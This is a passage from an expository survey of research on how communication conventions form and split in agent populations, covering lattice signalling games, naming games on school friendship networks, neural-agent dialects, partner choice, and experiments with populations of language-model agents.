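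Palombi and Toti point out that communities can't prevent consensus in the voter model, however isolated they are. Agents in this model aren't drawn towards the majority in their own group, so each contact between two groups brings the groups a little closer on average, and nothing pushes them apart again.

### Regions on a lattice

In *Talking to Neighbors*, Zollman (2005) placed 10,000 players of the lamp game on a square grid whose opposite edges were joined. Each played with its eight neighbours, as both sender and receiver, then copied the most successful neighbour if that neighbour had done better than itself. Zollman ran the model from 10,000 random assignments of strategies. In every run, each player ended up using one of the two perfect codes, and almost always both codes survived in separate regions. Under the replicator equation, by contrast, the two codes can coexist only if they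 are exactly tied, because the slightest lead for one grows until it takes over.

The borders on the lattice hold because there are always successful players behind them. A player on a straight border has five neighbours with its own code and three with the opposite one, so it succeeds 5/8 of the time, as do its three neighbours across the border. But the neighbour directly behind it deals only with players who share its code, and succeeds every time. The border player therefore copies that neighbour and keeps its code. In the two groups of eight, everybody has an outside partner, so nobody has a perfect score to copy, and one mistake can make a whole group lose its code. On the lattice, one mistake can at most eliminate a small pocket surrounded by the other code.

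Zollman says that the signals acquire regional meaning. The signal ka carries a full bit of information about the lamp to a listener who knows where the speaker lives, but almost none to a listener who doesn't.

Whether different codes persist depends on the learning rule. According to Zollman, Siegfried Berninghaus and Ulrich Schwalbe found that two conventions can also coexist on a lattice under best reply. Patrick Grim and colleagues studied a similar signalling game in which the sender gains nothing from success. Both codes survived when players copied their best neighbour, but one eventually took over when players combined their own strategy with that neighbour's (which Grim and colleagues call breeding). In the naming game, the borders between regions using different words wander until they meet and vanish, so a finite lattice also ends up with a single word.

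The number of regions depends on how far apart the agents are in the network. When 10,000 agents copy their best neighbour, a lattice where each agent has eight neighbours ends up with an average of nine regions, and a simple ring with 462. A wheel, which is a ring with one extra agent linked to all the others, always ends up with one. On the wheel, the first code to form can reach everyone within a few steps, whereas on the ring, other codes have time to form elsewhere. Randomly redirecting a few links also greatly reduces the number of regions. On a ring of 3,000 agents with eight partners each, redirecting 0.2% of the links leaves about 22 regions, and redirecting 3% leaves between two and three.

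Local play produces several codes, but it also makes each of them more likely to be a good one. Partial pooling, which traps some well-mixed populations when the lamp has three colours, did not survive in any of 10,000 lattice simulations. Suppose a patch of partial poolers is surrounded by players with a perfect code. A player just outside a corner of the patch has seven neighbours who share its code, so it succeeds at least 7/8 of the time. Even a partial pooler deep inside the patch succeeds only 2/3 of the time. The partial pooler at the corner therefore copies the player outside, and the patch shrinks.

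### Real friendships

Lattices are much more regular than human social networks. In *The Naming Game in Social Networks*, Lu, Korniss and Szymanski (2010) ran the naming game on networks of friendships that American pupils had listed in a national health survey. One network had 1,127 pupils from a high school and a middle school, with an average of 8.8 friends each. They ran the game on this network 10,000 times, each for 10,000 rounds, and each simulated pupil spoke once per round on average.

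| Words in use at the end | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| one | 10% |
| two | 35% |
| three | 55% |

For comparison, Lu and colleagues built a small-world graph with the same number of agents, average number of partners and clustering. Populations on that graph, which spreads its closed triangles evenly, reached consensus. So the split occurs because real friendships divide the pupils into communities with few links between them, not because of the number of closed triangles among friends.

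In the run that Lu and colleagues examined most closely, the last four words matched four groups of pupils: black and white pupils in the high school, and black and white pupils in the middle school. The two middle-school groups later settled on the same word, which they attributed to weaker racial segregation among the younger pupils' friendships. The communities matter much more than the starting point, since giving every agent its own word at the start hardly changed the results.

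Lu and colleagues write in their abstract that the split lasts indefinitely, but in the text they call it metastable, meaning long-lived but not permanent. The second description is accurate for a finite network. Luca Dall'Asta's thesis, *Dynamical Phenomena on Complex Networks*, explains why the split lasts so long. Each community quickly agrees on a word, and then the borders between words get stuck at the few links that join communities, because an agent at the end of such a link hears the other community's word from one partner and its own word from all the others.

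### How much the agents remember

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (June 2026) tested whether groups of language-model agents split in the same way, and whether this depends on how much the agents remember. They used 16 agents based on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, each with exactly three partners, and the payoffs of the letter game. In each round, one linked pair played, and both agents chose from ten letters after seeing their own last 2, 5 or 10 games. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran each combination of eight graphs and three memory lengths 18 times, for a total of 432 runs. Each run lasted 1,600 rounds, or 200 games per agent.

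Four of the graphs had short paths and little clustering. The other four had longer paths and more clustering, with agents bunched into groups. (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call these graphs decentralized and centralized, though no agent in either has more partners than any other.)

| Graphs | Memory length | Success in the last 50 rounds | Rounds to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short paths | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
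| Short paths | 5 | 91.5% | 482 |
| Short paths | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Clustered | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Clustered | 5 | 90.6% | 284 |
| Clustered | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

As memory grew, success fell and more letters stayed in use on both kinds of graph. Clustered graphs kept more letters than short-path graphs at every memory length, and short-path graphs ended up close to a single letter. With a memory of 10, agents on clustered graphs were more successful than those on short-path graphs, even though they used more letters.

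A simple graph shows how a connected population can settle into groups with different codes. It has 16 agents in four clusters of four, joined in a ring. Within each cluster, every pair of agents is linked except one. Every agent has three partners, and the graph has the same clustering (0.5) and longest path (six links) as the most clustered graph in the study. Only four of its 24 links run between clusters. If every cluster has its own letter, 83% of games succeed. If two neighbouring clusters share one letter and the other two share another, 92% succeed.

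Mehdizadeh and Hilbert count a run as settled once the number of letters in use stays within half a letter of the run's own final level, so a population can settle without agreeing. With a memory of 10, clustered graphs settled about three times as fast as short-path graphs (190 rounds against 615), but into a more fragmented state.

The agents' decisions suggest why memory has opposite effects on the two kinds of graph. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared the choices with two standard learning rules. Under reinforcement learning, an agent favours the letter that has brought it the best rewards. Under fictitious play, it expects partners to choose each letter as often as they have in the games it remembers, and picks the letter most likely to match. Fictitious play predicted the choices better at every memory length, especially at the shortest.

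Suppose each agent in the two groups of eight abandons its group's word when most of the partners it remembers used the other one. With a memory of 5 games, this happens about 1.6% of the time. With a memory of 10, it happens about 0.05% of the time, because an agent rarely meets that many outside partners in so few games. With a memory of 2, the two words tie 22% of the time, and the agent may then choose either. Longer memory therefore protects a group from outside influence, so the group settles early and keeps its own code. Short-path graphs have few such groups, and longer memory there mostly makes agents keep responding to old choices. An agent plays about once every eight rounds, so its last ten games go back about 80 rounds, when its partners may have been using different letters.

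Agents that connect different parts of a graph succeeded less often than others. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert measured this connecting role by betweenness, the share of shortest paths between other agents that pass through a given agent. Within a graph, an agent whose betweenness was 0.1 higher had a success rate about 5 percentage points lower with a memory of 2 and about 7 points lower with a memory of 5 or 10. This held in all eight graphs. Success rose by 8 to 13 points for each additional link among an agent's three partners. In the ring of four clusters, a bridging agent whose neighbouring cluster uses another letter can match only two of its three partners, so it would do worse even if it played as well as the others.

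Mehdizadeh and Hilbert limited runs to 1,600 rounds, so their study can't distinguish permanent splits from long-lived ones. They justify the limit with the naming-game rule that agreement takes about N^1.4 games, which is 49 for 16 agents. But this rule describes how the time grows with population size on graphs without strong communities, and a naming game on a graph with communities can stall for far longer. Clustered graphs with a memory of 2 took 926 rounds to settle, more than half of the run, so some of these populations may still have been changing when it ended.

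The results also come from a single model, Gemini. When Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 240 of the recorded histories to two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini in 95% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 94%. Small differences in individual choices could still add up over a whole run, and nobody reran the populations with the other models.

### Dialects among neural agents

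In the naming game, a hearer either knows a word or doesn't. Neural agents that describe many objects can partly understand one another, so their codes can differ to varying degrees. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers trained small networks from scratch to study how such differences arise.

Graesser and colleagues had pairs of agents look at different halves of the same picture, exchange messages and choose the right caption from ten. A game succeeded only if both were right. They trained five groups of five agents separately, so that each group developed its own code. They then joined the groups in a chain, where each had contact only with its neighbours. Agents in neighbouring groups came to understand each other almost as well as agents in the same group did. Understanding fell with distance along the chain, and agents at opposite ends did little better than chance. Linguists call this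 pattern a dialect continuum, and it is also found in the Scandinavian languages. When every group had contact with every other, all the codes became similar.

Doubling the size of the middle group brought the second, third and fourth groups closer together, but it left the groups at the ends of the chain, which never meet the middle group, less able to understand the rest. These results are averages of only three runs.

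Graesser and colleagues also joined two groups of ten agents that had learned separately. They linked each pair of agents from different groups with a fixed probability, and had pairs from different groups play twice as many games in total as pairs from the same group. The table shows success between the groups after 200,000 further plays.

| Chance that a possible link exists | Success between groups | Agents expected to have no outside partner |
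|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% | 35% |
| 15% | 51% | 20% |
| 20% | 66% | 11% |
| 50% | 67% | 0.1% |
| 75% | 66% | almost none |

The last column is calculated from the link probabilities, and it suggests that success stops rising because extra links add little once nearly everyone has an outside partner. Agents without an outside partner also learned the common code, by playing with members of their own group who had switched to it. How often the groups played each other also mattered. With a link probability of 20%, success was 52% when games between groups were half as common as games within them. The success rates were measured at a fixed time, so they can't show whether the poorly connected groups would have stayed apart or were only slower to merge.

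Graesser and colleagues paired agents as they were before contact with agents as they were afterwards to find out which group's code had prevailed. The first group always had ten members, and the second had between three and ten. When the sizes were clearly unequal, the final code was almost identical to the larger group's old code, and users of the smaller group's old code could hardly understand it. When the sizes were equal or nearly so, users of the final code could partly understand both old codes, so the final code was a mixture. In a well-mixed naming game, by contrast, a group of ten meeting a group of nine would end up with one of the two old words, because words can't blend.

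The mixture was also simpler, in the sense that agents were more certain about which message to send. Graesser and colleagues compare it to a creole, a language that arises from contact between other languages and often has a simpler structure. But they measured simplicity by the entropy of an agent's choice of messages, which would also fall if agents became more consistent without changing the structure of their code.

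Dubova, Moskvichev and Goldstone (2020), in *Reinforcement Communication Learning in Different Social Network Structures*, compared communication graphs using ten neural agents with four signals and four actions. A speaker sent a signal, both agents chose an action, and both earned a reward if the actions matched. A penalty for repeating one action too often kept them from ignoring the signals. After 120,000 games, agents on a fully connected graph and on random graphs had nearly identical codes. Agents on a ring, and on a ring with a few added links, had local dialects. Some agents on these graphs used one vocabulary to speak and another to listen.

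Agents on the ring and on the random graphs averaged two partners each, so the number of partners can't explain the difference. In a further experiment, the codes became more alike as Dubova and colleagues added long-distance links to the ring. Yet the agents on the plain ring earned the highest rewards. Like the language-model agents on clustered graphs, they did well with the few partners they had, so the lack of a common code didn't show in their average score.

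Kim and Oh (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Varying Group Sizes and Connectivities*, looked for dialects in a larger population with no separate groups. It had 64 agents that could see only colours and 64 that could see only shapes, so one of each kind had to cooperate to find, for example, a blue circle among ten objects. Kim and Oh placed each kind in a line and let agents talk only to those at nearby positions in the other line. With a range of one position, small clusters formed, each with its own messages. With a range of 16, regional dialects formed, and agents that were closer together used more similar messages. Pairs that had never met during training also understood each other better as the range grew.

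Which agents are linked matters even when the number of links is fixed. Kim and Oh used 16 agents of each kind, with three outgoing links per agent, and measured success over all pairs, linked or not.

| Links | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 23.6% |
| Everyone to the same three agents | 38.4% |
| Three nearest agents | 45.4% |
| Three random agents | 57.8% |
| Three chosen by an optimizer | 89.4% |
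| All 16 | 95.0% |

In the best graph, one agent on each side had more than twelve incoming links and connected most of the others. A search algorithm had chosen the links to maximize this success rate, so the result shows what is possible with few links, but a population might not form such a graph by itself. Kim and Oh also passed the listener's error signal back through the message into the speaker's network during training. This adjusts the two agents almost as if they were one network, and independent agents have no such channel.

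### When being different pays

In the splits described so far, every agent would be at least as well off with a single code, and the groups keep different codes only because no agent can establish a shared one alone. Noronha and Kaneko (2025) argue in *A Self-Organized Tower of Babel* that groups also have a reason to differ, because people use language both to share information with their own group and to keep it from others, who might exploit it.

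In their model, each agent on a square lattice has a language made of 16 features, written as a string of ones and zeros. Two agents understand each other better the more ones they have in the same positions. An agent's fitness is

F = α × (average number of ones shared with its four neighbours) + γ × (average number of positions in which it differs from everyone).

The first term rewards an agent for understanding its neighbours, and the second rewards it for being unlike the population as a whole. An agent fitter than at least one of its neighbours replaces the least fit one with a copy of itself, and features occasionally change at random.

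Suppose everyone has all 16 features, and one agent loses a feature. Sharing one fewer feature with each neighbour lowers its fitness by α, but differing from everyone else in one position raises it by γ. Each neighbour's fitness falls by α/4, because one of its four neighbours now shares one feature fewer with it. The changed agent is therefore fitter than its neighbours if γ − α is greater than −α/4, which means α/γ is less than 4/3. In the simulations, many languages persisted when the ratio was below about 1.4, and the population settled on one language above that. The exact threshold depends on the mutation rate, the size of the lattice and the starting state.

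Below the threshold, a language loses its advantage as it spreads, because its speakers differ from fewer others. The largest language therefore covered about a quarter of the lattice regardless of the lattice's size, and making the population 16 times as large raised the number of languages only from 20 to about 30. The borders between languages stop moving when the agents on either side are about equally fit, even if one language serves the agents in its interior much better than the other does.

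Mutation upsets this balance. A new language that appears inside a region usually dies out at once, because its neighbours are well matched to one another. Agents on a border are less fit and easier to replace, and a new language that shares features with the languages on both sides can spread between them. The population then shifts quickly to a new arrangement and stays there until the next successful mutation. The model allows each agent only one language, but Noronha and Kaneko acknowledge that a bilingual agent could keep a private language for its neighbours and still speak a common one with everyone else.

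## What happens when agents choose whom they talk to?

In the populations described so far, nothing an agent did affected whom it met. If agents can pick their partners and return to those they have understood before, the graph of who meets whom starts to depend on the words they use. Agents that share a word meet more often and confirm each other's use of it, while agents with different words have fewer chances to settle the difference.

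Take two groups of eight again, one saying ka and the other mo, but remove the fixed graph. Each speaker now picks a hearer with a probability proportional to the pair's past success rate plus a small constant ε, which keeps every pair possible. Before any games, all pairs are equally likely, so 8 of every 15 choices (53%) fall on the other group. Once the groups have settled, each agent has seven partners with a success rate near 1 and eight with a success rate of 0. If ε is 0.01, the chance of choosing an outsider is

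(8 × 0.01) / (7 × 1.01 + 8 × 0.01) = 1.1%.

On a fixed graph, two large groups playing the naming game keep using different names as long as fewer than 11.7% of games are between the groups. These agents play a far smaller share of their games across groups, solely because they return to partners who have understood them.

### Talking to those who understood

This rule for choosing partners comes from Lipowska and Lipowski's *Naming Game on Adaptive Weighted Networks* (2011). They found that the outcome depends on the population size N and on ε, apparently through the product Nε². They don't derive this rigorously, but they give an argument for the late stage, when nearly everyone says ka and a few agents still say mo. To switch, a mo agent has to hear ka from a majority speaker, which adds the word to its list, and then choose a majority agent as its hearer and say ka. Majority speakers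 have about N established partners each, so a given mo agent hears from them at a rate proportional to ε. The mo agent has few established partners, so it picks a majority agent with a probability of about Nε. The product of the two is proportional to Nε².

With 1,000 agents and ε = 0.0001, the population soon agreed on one word. With ε = 0.000001, which makes the product 10,000 times smaller, 11 words with at least 20 or so users each were still in use after 300,000 population rounds. In the simulations with this smaller product, nearly all games succeeded after about 1,000 population rounds, but no word became dominant until about 30,000.

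For a fixed ε, a large enough population always ends up with one word, because agents in a larger population have more outsiders to choose from. But while 1,000 agents agree on a word when ε is 0.0001, a population with ε of one in a million would need ten million agents to reach the same value of Nε².

Partner choice also lets codes succeed that would fail in a well-mixed population. In *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks*, 100 agents played the lamp game and learned both a strategy and a set of preferred partners with the urn rule, plus slight forgetting and occasional random choices. No agent in 1,000 runs ended up mainly ignoring the lamp or the signal. Separate groups formed only if agents could learn whom to visit. In 87% of runs, one group consisted of hybrid agents, which send with one code and interpret with the other and so have to avoid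 their own type.

An outsider who overhears a hybrid group learns nothing about the lamp, because half of the members use ka for red and the other half use it for green. Hybrid groups are more common in larger games. With three colours, there are six ordinary codes but 15 complementary hybrid pairs, and on average 71% of agents joined a hybrid group.

Whether several codes survive also depends on how quickly agents learn about their partners. When agents learned about partners ten times faster, the two ordinary codes and the hybrid type all survived in 94% of runs, compared with 40% at the normal speed. Faster partner learning lets a few agents who happen to understand one another withdraw before other codes reach them. Models of changing opinions behave similarly. *General coevolution of topology and dynamics in networks* (Herrera, 2011) links the break-up of a network to the difference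 in speed between agents changing their state and changing their neighbours. In *Fragmentation transition in a coevolving network with link-state dynamics* (2014), an agent who dislikes the language of a conversation can try to change it, or end the conversation and start one with somebody else in its preferred language. If agents replace their partners often enough, the network breaks into two parts of similar size.

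Whether a population splits depends on what agents look for in a partner. In *On the evolutionary language game in structured and adaptive populations* (Danovski and Brede, 2022), 400 agents replaced their links while their languages evolved. An agent dropped one partner and usually chose a new one with a probability proportional to how well that candidate communicated with its own neighbours. Almost 25% of agents ended up with no partners, outside a dense core that communicated as well as a population with fixed links. The population did not divide into rival codes.

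The rule favours agents that communicate well with others, whether or not they share the chooser's language, so all choosers favour the same candidates. An agent with no links left scores zero, and others can reconnect to it only through the 10% of choices made at random. With 400 agents, a given isolated agent gets such a link about once in 4,000 replacements.

### The distance at which contact ends

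A constant like ε leaves some chance of contact between groups, but a strict threshold can remove it. Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, tested such a threshold on language models whose internal scores they could read. Before an agent picks one of ten labels, the model gives each label a probability. Two agents may meet in a round only if their probabilities were close enough in the previous round.

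Saab and Abdallah measure closeness with the Jensen–Shannon distance. If p and q are the two agents' probabilities for each label, and m is the average of p and q, then

D(p, q) = √( ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m) ).

The distance is 0 for identical agents and about 0.83 for agents that never favour the same label. The table shows two agents with opposite preferences between two labels, with the threshold set to 0.25, the main value in the experiments.

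| First agent, ka/mo | Second agent, ka/mo | Distance | Can they meet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 40% / 60% | 0.14 | yes |
| 67% / 33% | 33% / 67% | 0.24 | yes |
| 70% / 30% | 30% / 70% | 0.29 | no |
| 90% / 10% | 10% / 90% | 0.61 | no |

Contact therefore ends while both agents still quite often choose the other's label.

For whole groups, let every agent stay within a distance B₁ or B₂ of the centre of its own group, and let Δ be the threshold. No member of one group can ever meet a member of the other if

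distance between the centres > Δ + B₁ + B₂.

Two agents from different groups can meet only if they are within Δ of each other. Their groups' centres would then be at most B₁ + Δ + B₂ apart, which the condition rules out. For example, if the centres are at 90/10 and 10/90 and each agent stays within 0.15 of its centre, the right-hand side is 0.55 and the distance between the centres is 0.61, so no link can form. For scale, an agent at 80/20 is 0.10 from the 90/10 centre. The condition holds only as long as the agents stay near their centres, but agents who hear only their own group's label have little reason to leave.

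### Ten agents, four models

The main population had ten agents: three copies each of two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models from Alibaba, two copies of Yi (6 billion) and two of TinyLlama (1.1 billion). In each round, paired agents chose among ten nonsense labels such as vel and sol, and earned 1 point for a match. Each prompt listed the agent's last 0, 3 or 10 games, including both players' labels. Saab and Abdallah varied the memory length, the temperature and the threshold, and ran each combination with three random seeds, for 189 runs of 200 rounds each.

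Similarity routing determines who talks to whom, but it also leaves out any agent with nobody similar enough to talk to. Saab and Abdallah separated these effects by replaying each run's schedule with random partners. One control kept the same participants in each round. Another kept only the number of conversations and spread them over all ten agents. They also ran a version in which every agent took part in every round, with partners matched to be as similar as possible.

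| How agents got partners | Runs that ended in consensus | Final conventionality, runs with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Similar agents only | 21 of 189 | 0.40 |
| Same participants, random partners | 31 of 189 | 0.51 |
| Same number of conversations, spread evenly | 78 of 189 | 0.85 |
| Everyone takes part, most similar partners | 0 of 27 | 0.28 |
| Everyone takes part, different groups first | 14 of 27 | 0.91 |

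The gain from 21 to 31 successes is fairly weak evidence that similar partners do harm. All 21 successes came from one seed, in which everybody took part in every round. In that seed, the two random controls have the same design but reached consensus in 31 and 26 of 42 runs, so a difference of five can arise by chance. Better evidence is that none of the 21 populations stayed in agreement for the last 20 rounds, whereas 28 of the 31 did.

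In the other two seeds, similarity routing left at least one agent without a partner for all 199 rounds after the first, so that agent couldn't learn which label the others had adopted. Randomly pairing the agents that still had conversations produced consensus in none of the 84 runs with memory, but spreading the same number of conversations evenly across all agents produced it in 52 of 84.

The clearest evidence that partner choice alone can keep a population divided comes from runs in which every agent took part. When all agents interacted with their most similar partners, they never reached consensus in any round. Among ten copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, similarity routing also paired every agent in every round, and none of the 126 runs with memory reached consensus. All 18 runs with random partners did. Copies of TinyLlama, however, ended in consensus in 45 of 189 runs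 under similarity routing. The threshold divides a population only if its agents move apart before their shared history makes them converge.

Different models prefer different labels before they play, so the groups might simply reflect those preferences. To test this, Saab and Abdallah subtracted each model's default preferences before measuring similarity. None of 189 runs reached consensus even briefly, so default preferences can't be the whole explanation. But the adjustment also cut the number of conversations by about 40%, so we can't tell from this test how much default preferences contribute.

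When the prompt had no memory of what partners had said, no run ended in consensus, regardless of which agents met. Deliberately bringing different groups together did not help. In a further test, agents kept their three-game memory but saw a placeholder instead of each partner's label, and they never reached full agreement in any round.

More agreement did not always help. When six copies of a Qwen model answered 100 multiple-choice questions the model was uncertain about, similarity routing reduced the share of runs that agreed on the right answer from 14% to 8%, and the share that agreed on a wrong answer from 28% to 18%. Accuracy stayed at about 33%.

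### Meeting without adopting

Some mixed populations stayed divided even though their members met constantly. One consisted of three Qwen agents with 32 billion parameters, three Qwen agents with 7 billion, two Yi agents and two TinyLlama agents, each with a memory of three games. Every run ended with eight agents saying "sol" and the two Yi agents saying "vel", both under random pairing and under two methods that deliberately paired disagreeing agents.

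Saab and Abdallah counted how often agents that met a partner with a different label used the partner's label in the next round. Each figure is based on about 1,000 such meetings.

| Pairing | Yi adopts another model's label | Another model adopts Yi's label |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| Agents in different score groups first | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Agents with different labels first | 3.0% | 5.7% |

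The low rates on the right are expected of a settled majority, since an agent that usually hears sol has good reason to ignore one vel. The Yi agents almost never switched, even though they had good reason to. Under random pairing, eight of a Yi agent's nine possible partners say sol, so about 70% of the time all three games in its memory were with sol users.

Populations made only of Yi copies reached consensus in 17 of 18 runs with memory and random partners. But when researchers showed a single Yi model three games that all pointed to sol, it made sol its top choice only half the time, while the Qwen models always did. TinyLlama always followed the games when they pointed to sol and never when they pointed to vel. In a population with all three, the same evidence can therefore push the models in different directions.

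Which models share the population matters more than how well each one coordinates alone. Ten Qwen agents of three sizes agreed in every run with random partners, and they still agreed after TinyLlama replaced two of them. When Yi replaced the same two, all three populations with random partners reached agreement at some point, but none kept it through the last 20 rounds. Each comparison has only three runs, so the results show that a pair of models can be incompatible but give little idea of how common this is.

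### Agreeing and then drifting apart

A population can also reach agreement and then lose it. Saab and Abdallah compared populations of ten copies of Qwen2.5, using the 14-billion-parameter version in 72 runs and the 32-billion-parameter version in another 72. In all the runs, the agents had memory and there was no similarity threshold.

| | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached consensus | 72 | 72 |
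| Runs that then left it | 72 | 3 |
| Runs in consensus in the last round | 31 | 72 |
| Runs in consensus for all of the last 20 rounds | 0 | 72 |

After first agreeing, the smaller model's populations spent more than half of the remaining rounds out of consensus. This happened even though the smaller model gave its preferred label a probability of 98.6% at that first agreement, slightly more than the larger model did.

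The two models differ in how much weight they give to the latest game. Saab and Abdallah showed each model a history of three games, two with one label and one with another, and changed only the order. When the minority label came first, both models almost always chose the majority label. When it came last, the smaller model chose it 92% of the time and the larger model 25%. Even after four games with the other label, the smaller model chose the newest label 69% of the time and the larger model 3%. So if one agent in a population that has agreed on a label happens to pick another, a partner running the smaller model will probably copy it in the next round and may pass it on.

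To check this, the researchers planted a conflicting game in the memories of some agents in populations that had already agreed. When it was the newest memory, it broke the agreement in all 18 runs for each model. When it was the oldest, it broke the agreement in 10 of 18 runs for the smaller model and none for the larger. But every population recovered once the planting stopped, so sensitivity to order doesn't fully explain why the smaller model's populations keep falling out of agreement on their own.

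### Adapting or sorting on Moltbook

When agents on a public platform can choose which community to post in, a community may develop its own way of writing without any agent changing how it writes. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, looked for this on Moltbook, a site similar to Reddit where only AI agents post. Their data came from a public archive of 3.1 million posts by about 179,000 agents in 8,683 communities, covering 27 January to 6 May 2026. They excluded the general forum and analysed the 42 other communities that were active enough for their tests, which together had 377,018 posts by 46,258 agents.

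Li and colleagues measured how similar the posts in each community were each week, using an embedding model that turns posts with similar content into similar lists of numbers. Similarity rose significantly in 12 of the 42 communities and fell significantly in eight, while posts sampled from across the communities became slightly less alike. The communities' vocabularies also became more different. A measure of the difference between two communities' word frequencies rose from 0.39 to 0.52, averaged across all pairs.

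Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the agents active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks, which should have grown more alike if they were adapting to their communities. None of the communities that had converged overall showed significant convergence among these agents. Newcomers' first posts were already similar to those of the community they chose, with an average similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a randomly chosen other community. Agents whose posts were typical of their community also stayed slightly longer, 3.7 weeks against 3.4, and posted more often. Li and colleagues conclude that communities attract and keep agents that already write in a similar way.

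The evidence against gradual adaptation is stronger than the evidence for attraction. An agent's first post in a cryptocurrency forum will resemble other posts there simply because they share a topic. Li and colleagues found that the agents' public profiles explained only 5.6% of the variation in newcomers' similarity, but they couldn't see the agents' system prompts, the standing instructions that set each agent's interests and style. Agents also see the current thread when they write, so a first post may already imitate what the agent has just read, which would be adaptation within minutes.

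The community that converged most, usdc, fits the attraction account poorly. Only 2% of its agents first posted in the second half of the period, so arrivals can hardly explain the later part of its trend. Communities with more newcomers also converged less. Departures could still have made such communities more uniform, but typical and untypical agents differed by only about two days in how long they stayed. The measure of typicality is also biased towards frequent posters, because it compares each post with the average of all other posts that week, including those by the same agent. In the smallest community, which had about 42 posts a week, an agent that wrote eight posts in a week would have written about a fifth of them.

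Individual agents changed little over the weeks, which is unsurprising because they apparently had no long-term memory of their own. In Saab and Abdallah's experiments, agents without a record of past games never settled on a common label either. Diverging vocabularies don't mean that the communities have separate codes in the sense of the lamp game, because the agents write in human languages and forums on different subjects use different words anyway. Li and colleagues did not test whether agents from one community misunderstand posts from another. Assigning agents to communities at random would be a cleaner test of adaptation, because any convergence that followed could not come from agents choosing where to post.

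## How many symbols should the agents have?

The players of the lamp game have one syllable for each colour, while agents in the minimal naming game can always invent another word. Most experiments lie between these extremes. The experimenter sets a symbol budget, the number of distinct symbols or messages that the agents can use. Agents have to use one symbol for several things if the budget is too small, and different agents may use different symbols for the same thing if it is large.

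### What the messages can carry

If there are V symbols and every message is L symbols long, the agents have V^L possible messages, a number researchers call the channel capacity. With two symbols and messages three symbols long, they have 2³ = 8 messages, enough to name eight objects.

How many messages the agents need depends on what the receiver already knows. A receiver that has to identify one of K objects from the message alone needs K different messages. In a referential game, the message only has to separate the target from the other candidates in view. If there are C equally likely candidates and the sender can send only one of V symbols, where V is smaller than C, the success rate can't exceed V/C, because the receiver picks one candidate for each symbol and so can pick at most V different candidates in any given scene. With two symbols and ten candidates, the limit is 20%.

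Agents may need to change what their symbols mean from scene to scene to reach the limit. With eight objects, four messages, and four candidates in each round, the limit is 4/4, or 100%. The agents could reach it by agreeing on a ranking of all eight objects and sending the target's rank among the four candidates. If each message instead always stands for the same two objects, both objects are among the candidates in three rounds out of seven, and the receiver has to guess between them. Success is then 1 − 3/7 × 1/2, or about 79%.

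*Context-dependent communication under environmental constraints* (2023) tested the effect of reducing each agent's fitness in proportion to the size of its vocabulary. Vocabularies shrank from just over four signals to between 1.4 and 2.6, and signals became ambiguous in almost every condition. One signal covered red circles, yellow squares and sometimes green circles and green squares. Senders that could see the receiver's surroundings used fewer signals than senders that saw only the target, and did about equally well. Ambiguity still caused failures when, for example, a green triangle and a green circle appeared together and the signal could mean either.

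### Counting the codes

Suppose each of K meanings gets a symbol of its own. There are V choices for the first meaning, V − 1 for the next, and so on, which gives

V! / (V − K)!

possible codes. For the lamp with two colours and two syllables, the formula gives the familiar two codes. For three meanings, the number grows quickly with the budget. The table assumes that two groups never meet and that each is equally likely to settle on any code.

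| Symbols available | Codes for three meanings | Chance that both groups settle on the same code | Chance that a word used in one group has a meaning in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1 in 6 | 100% |
| 10 | 720 | 1 in 720 | 30% |
| 100 | 970,200 | 1 in 970,200 | 3% |

Having more symbols therefore makes separate groups much less likely to agree, but it also makes it easier for them to learn each other's words later. With three symbols, every word from another group already has a meaning in the listener's own group, usually a different one. With 100, the word is nearly always new to the listener, who can learn it without unlearning any others.

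Extra symbols also let one population use several codes and still succeed, as the two camps of lamp-game players did with four syllables between them. The different symbols for one colour are then synonyms. If there are only as many symbols as meanings, any synonym forces some other meanings to share a symbol. A symbol with several meanings is a homonym, and partial pooling is the smallest case in which a code has both synonyms and homonyms.

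With spare symbols, partly pooled codes make up a smaller share of the possible outcomes. For urn learners with three colours, three syllables allow six perfect codes and nine partly pooled ones, while ten syllables allow 55,980 codes that always succeed and 30 partly pooled ones. Nobody has shown how likely each outcome is, so the true odds of avoiding partial pooling may be less favourable than these counts suggest. All 55,980 successful codes contain synonyms, because these learners never abandon a syllable.

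Whether synonyms last depends on the learning rule. Baronchelli and colleagues say that human languages have several homonyms but that true synonyms are extremely rare. In their naming game, the deletions after each success eventually remove every synonym. Reinforcement alone can leave some in place. In *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2018), 10,000 agents that could all meet one another learned words for ten objects. They settled on a word that meant only that object in some cases, but kept a mixture of synonyms and homonyms in others.

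### Ten agents, 2 to 500 symbols

Toquebiau and colleagues tested nine symbol budgets, from 2 to 500, in populations of ten neural agents. The agents played the researchers' game with photographs of celebrities' faces, ten candidates at a time and one symbol per message. Each population trained for two million interactions. In some populations every agent both spoke and listened, and in others half the agents always spoke and half always listened.

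With two symbols, bidirectional agents succeeded in 19.84% of rounds, just under the 20% limit. The table shows three larger symbol budgets. A symbol counts as in use if it belongs to the smallest set that makes up 95% of the symbols the agents send.

| Symbols available | Bidirectional agents: success | Symbols in use | Conventionality | Fixed roles: conventionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76% | 10 | over 90% | 80.5% |
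| 100 | over 96% | 31–35 | over 81% | 18.5% |
| 500 | over 96% | 31–35 | over 81% | 6.1% |

When agents have too few symbols, they speak alike but cannot make all the distinctions the task requires. With 35 symbols, bidirectional agents succeed nearly every time, and they use about the same number even when given more. Toquebiau and colleagues tested no budget between 10 and 35, so extra symbols could stop helping anywhere in that range.

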